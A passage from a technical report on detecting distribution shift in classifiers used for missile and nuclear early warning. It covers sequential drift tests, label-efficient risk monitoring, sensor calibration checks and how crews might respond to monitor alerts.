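The version for drifting data averages errors over the whole period since monitoring began, so it can be slow to detect a sudden increase. Suppose a false-track filter wrongly keeps 20% of false tracks for two years, then suddenly keeps 40%, and the acceptable increase is 5 percentage points. The average doesn't pass 25% until eight months after the change, and the alert would come later still. Starting a new test every day solves this but replaces the lifetime guarantee with one on the average time between false alerts.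 If each test has a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alert, that average is at least 1,000 days.

A fixed tolerance of a few percentage points is also useless for very rare errors. In the earlier bell-curve example, the false positive rate rose from 0.003% to 0.135%, an increase far smaller than the tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas offer a version that tests for a relative increase instead. If engineers can specify both rates in advance, they could also use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. A running number again starts at 1. Each false positive multiplies it by about 43, and each correctly labeled harmless event shrinks it by about 0.13%. Alerting when the number reaches 20 limits the chance of ever raising a false alert to 5%. At the higher rate, the second false positive would typically trigger the alert, after about a week. But two tracks from the same cloud could also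 trigger it, so analysts must count related tracks only once.

### Making do with fewer labels

Later work tries to reduce the need for labels. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model to supply provisional labels and a few true labels to correct for its mistakes. Suppose the classifier's error rate on a large batch is 4% according to the second model's labels. On a small sample that experts have also labeled, the classifier's error rate is 3% according to the second model's labels and 5% according to the experts'. The second model's labels give an estimate 2 percentage points too low on that sample, so the corrected estimate for the large batch is 6%.

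The correction keeps false alerts within the limit even if the second model is bad, although a bad model speeds up alerts very little. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on images with gradually increasing noise, with one true label for every 15 unlabelled images. The error rate passed the acceptable limit at step 600. Their method issued an alert at about step 760, compared with 800 when using true labels alone. A method without any true labels never issued an alert. Methods without true labels rely on an assumption about how well the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, which is hard to check after a shift.

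This improvement is modest, and the experiments generally allowed a 25% lifetime chance of a false alert, which seems high for a warning system. A stricter limit would lengthen delays.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses a betting method to track the current error rate instead of the average since the start, which avoids the eight-month delay in the filter example. It also notes that little can be guaranteed about future safety when the next shift is unpredictable. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends error tracking to classifiers that keep adjusting themselves in service. Such a classifier would be hard to approve for strategic warning, because the version in use would no longer be the one engineers tested.

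### Checking the sensor itself

Events can look unusual because the world has changed or because the instrument has. Engineers can check the instrument separately by pointing it at a source of known brightness. Many infrared instruments carry a blackbody, a dark plate with a known temperature. Engineers can use that temperature to calculate how much infrared light the plate emits, so if the reading is 2% too high, the detector has probably drifted.

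A reference plate inside the instrument cannot reveal dirt on a mirror in front of it, and the plate's thermometer can drift. Stars with steady, well-measured brightness are a useful second reference because their light passes through the whole telescope.

Engineers can also compare readings from two satellites that view the same scene. Suppose each reading has a random error of 5%. The difference between two readings then has a random error of 5% × √2, or about 7%. Averaging over 400 shared scenes reduces this to about 0.35%, so a drift of 1% in one satellite would stand out. Engineers could not tell from two satellites which had drifted, but comparing both with a third would usually show them. The comparison works best on scenes that look alike from both angles. It would miss a fault that affects every satellite equally, such as an error in shared calibration software.

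Agahi suggests that AI could recognise faulty sensors from unusual patterns in their readings. A monitor for technical faults also has to cover the rest of the path from sensor to screen, because the chip that failed in 1980 was in a communications computer.

In an experiment close to a sensor check, Luo and colleagues tilted the simulated aircraft's camera slightly, as if something had knocked it. Their method detected the change in all 100 runs, after 22 images on average, and issued no false alerts in 100 runs with the camera straight. But the alert could only indicate that the images had changed, and someone would still have had to find out why.

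Calibration checks are more informative about whether the fault lies in the instrument, because a missile launch does not alter the calibration plate inside the satellite. If the plate and the stars look normal while everything else looks strange, the cause is probably outside the instrument. This inference could fail if an attacker dazzled the sensor with a laser.

### An attack would also look unusual

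A real nuclear attack would also differ from the training data, so a monitor can detect that an input is new but not whether it is harmless. A high novelty score in a classifier's monitor is a reason to distrust the classifier, but some radar researchers use novelty as the sign of a possible target. *GEPC* (2026) treats patches of empty sea as normal and patches containing ships as out-of-distribution. *Benchmarking Suite for Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery Anomaly Detection (SARIAD) Algorithms* (2025) counts a military vehicle as the anomaly.

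Both interpretations can be right. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of events from a real attack and 5% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 95/5, or 19. If the odds were one in 7.8 million beforehand, as in the earlier illustration of one attack in a century, they become about one in 410,000. The flagged event is almost certainly harmless, but a system that automatically discarded flagged events would discard 95% of the events from a real attack.

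In an attack, a label-free monitor for single events could treat most of the missiles as familiar if their flames resembled those of test launches, while a label-free stream monitor would react to the number and timing of the launches. The recency method can issue an alert after as few as 13 recordings, which might come within minutes of the start of a large attack. If the alert automatically switched off the classifier, the crew would lose it during the attack. An enemy who knew this rule might also trigger it before attacking, using decoys or jamming.

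### What to do after an alert

The table compares five responses to an alert. The effects listed are judgements based on how each response works, because no armed force has published a comparison.

| Response | Effect on false alarms | Effect on missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | Fewer | More, unless the shift also raised the scores of real launches |
| Withhold the classifier's verdict | Fewer, if no verdict means no warning | Many more, unless someone else examines the event |
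| Return to the older algorithm | Back to the older algorithm's rate, if the shift does not affect it too | The same |
| Call for human review | Probably fewer, if the crew has time and independent evidence | Probably fewer than with withholding alone, but delays could cause some |
| Retrain the classifier | Fewer later, if the new labels are right | Unknown until engineers have tested the new version |

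Raising the threshold is a quick way to reduce false positives after a shift, but it can make the classifier miss more real launches. Suppose launch scores have the same spread as harmless scores, and their mean is 6 standard deviations above the original harmless mean. A threshold 4 standard deviations above the original harmless mean misses 2.3% of launches. If a shift raises only the harmless scores by 1 standard deviation, raising the threshold to 5 restores the old false positive rate but misses 15.9% of launches. Engineers should know how the shift has affected the scores of real launches before they raise the threshold.

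When the system withholds a verdict, someone still has to decide whether "no verdict" counts as a warning, and either default causes errors. In peacetime, sending every flagged event to a person avoids the need for a default. If the monitor flags 5% of candidate events, that is about 11 a day, which a crew could manage. In a crisis, the monitor might flag most events, as happened with the radar images from a higher angle, and the crew would have less time for each decision. Reviewers also need the original measurements, not just the classifier's label.

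The older algorithm is a useful backup because staff already know its faults. It can still fail if the change affects the sensor, because its rules were also tuned to the old readings. Staff would have to keep it running and practise with it, which costs money. For a false-track filter, the backup can simply be to show every track again. Crews would have more tracks to look at, but no more than before the filter was installed.

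Retraining is the only one of the five that repairs the classifier itself, but it is the slowest. Analysts must first collect and label events from the new conditions, and the new version has to go through testing again. If they mislabel a new kind of missile as harmless, retraining will make the classifier label it as harmless too.

The best immediate response to a monitor's alert depends on what the classifier does. A filter that hides tracks should show any track that the monitor flags, because checking an extra track takes the crew a little time, while a hidden missile could kill people. A classifier that supports strategic warning should keep displaying its label, with a notice that the event is unlike its training data, while the crew checks the separate radar and infrared readings. An alert should not change the threshold automatically in either case. Commanders would need to settle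 these rules in peacetime, when a mistaken alert does little harm and they can practise the response.
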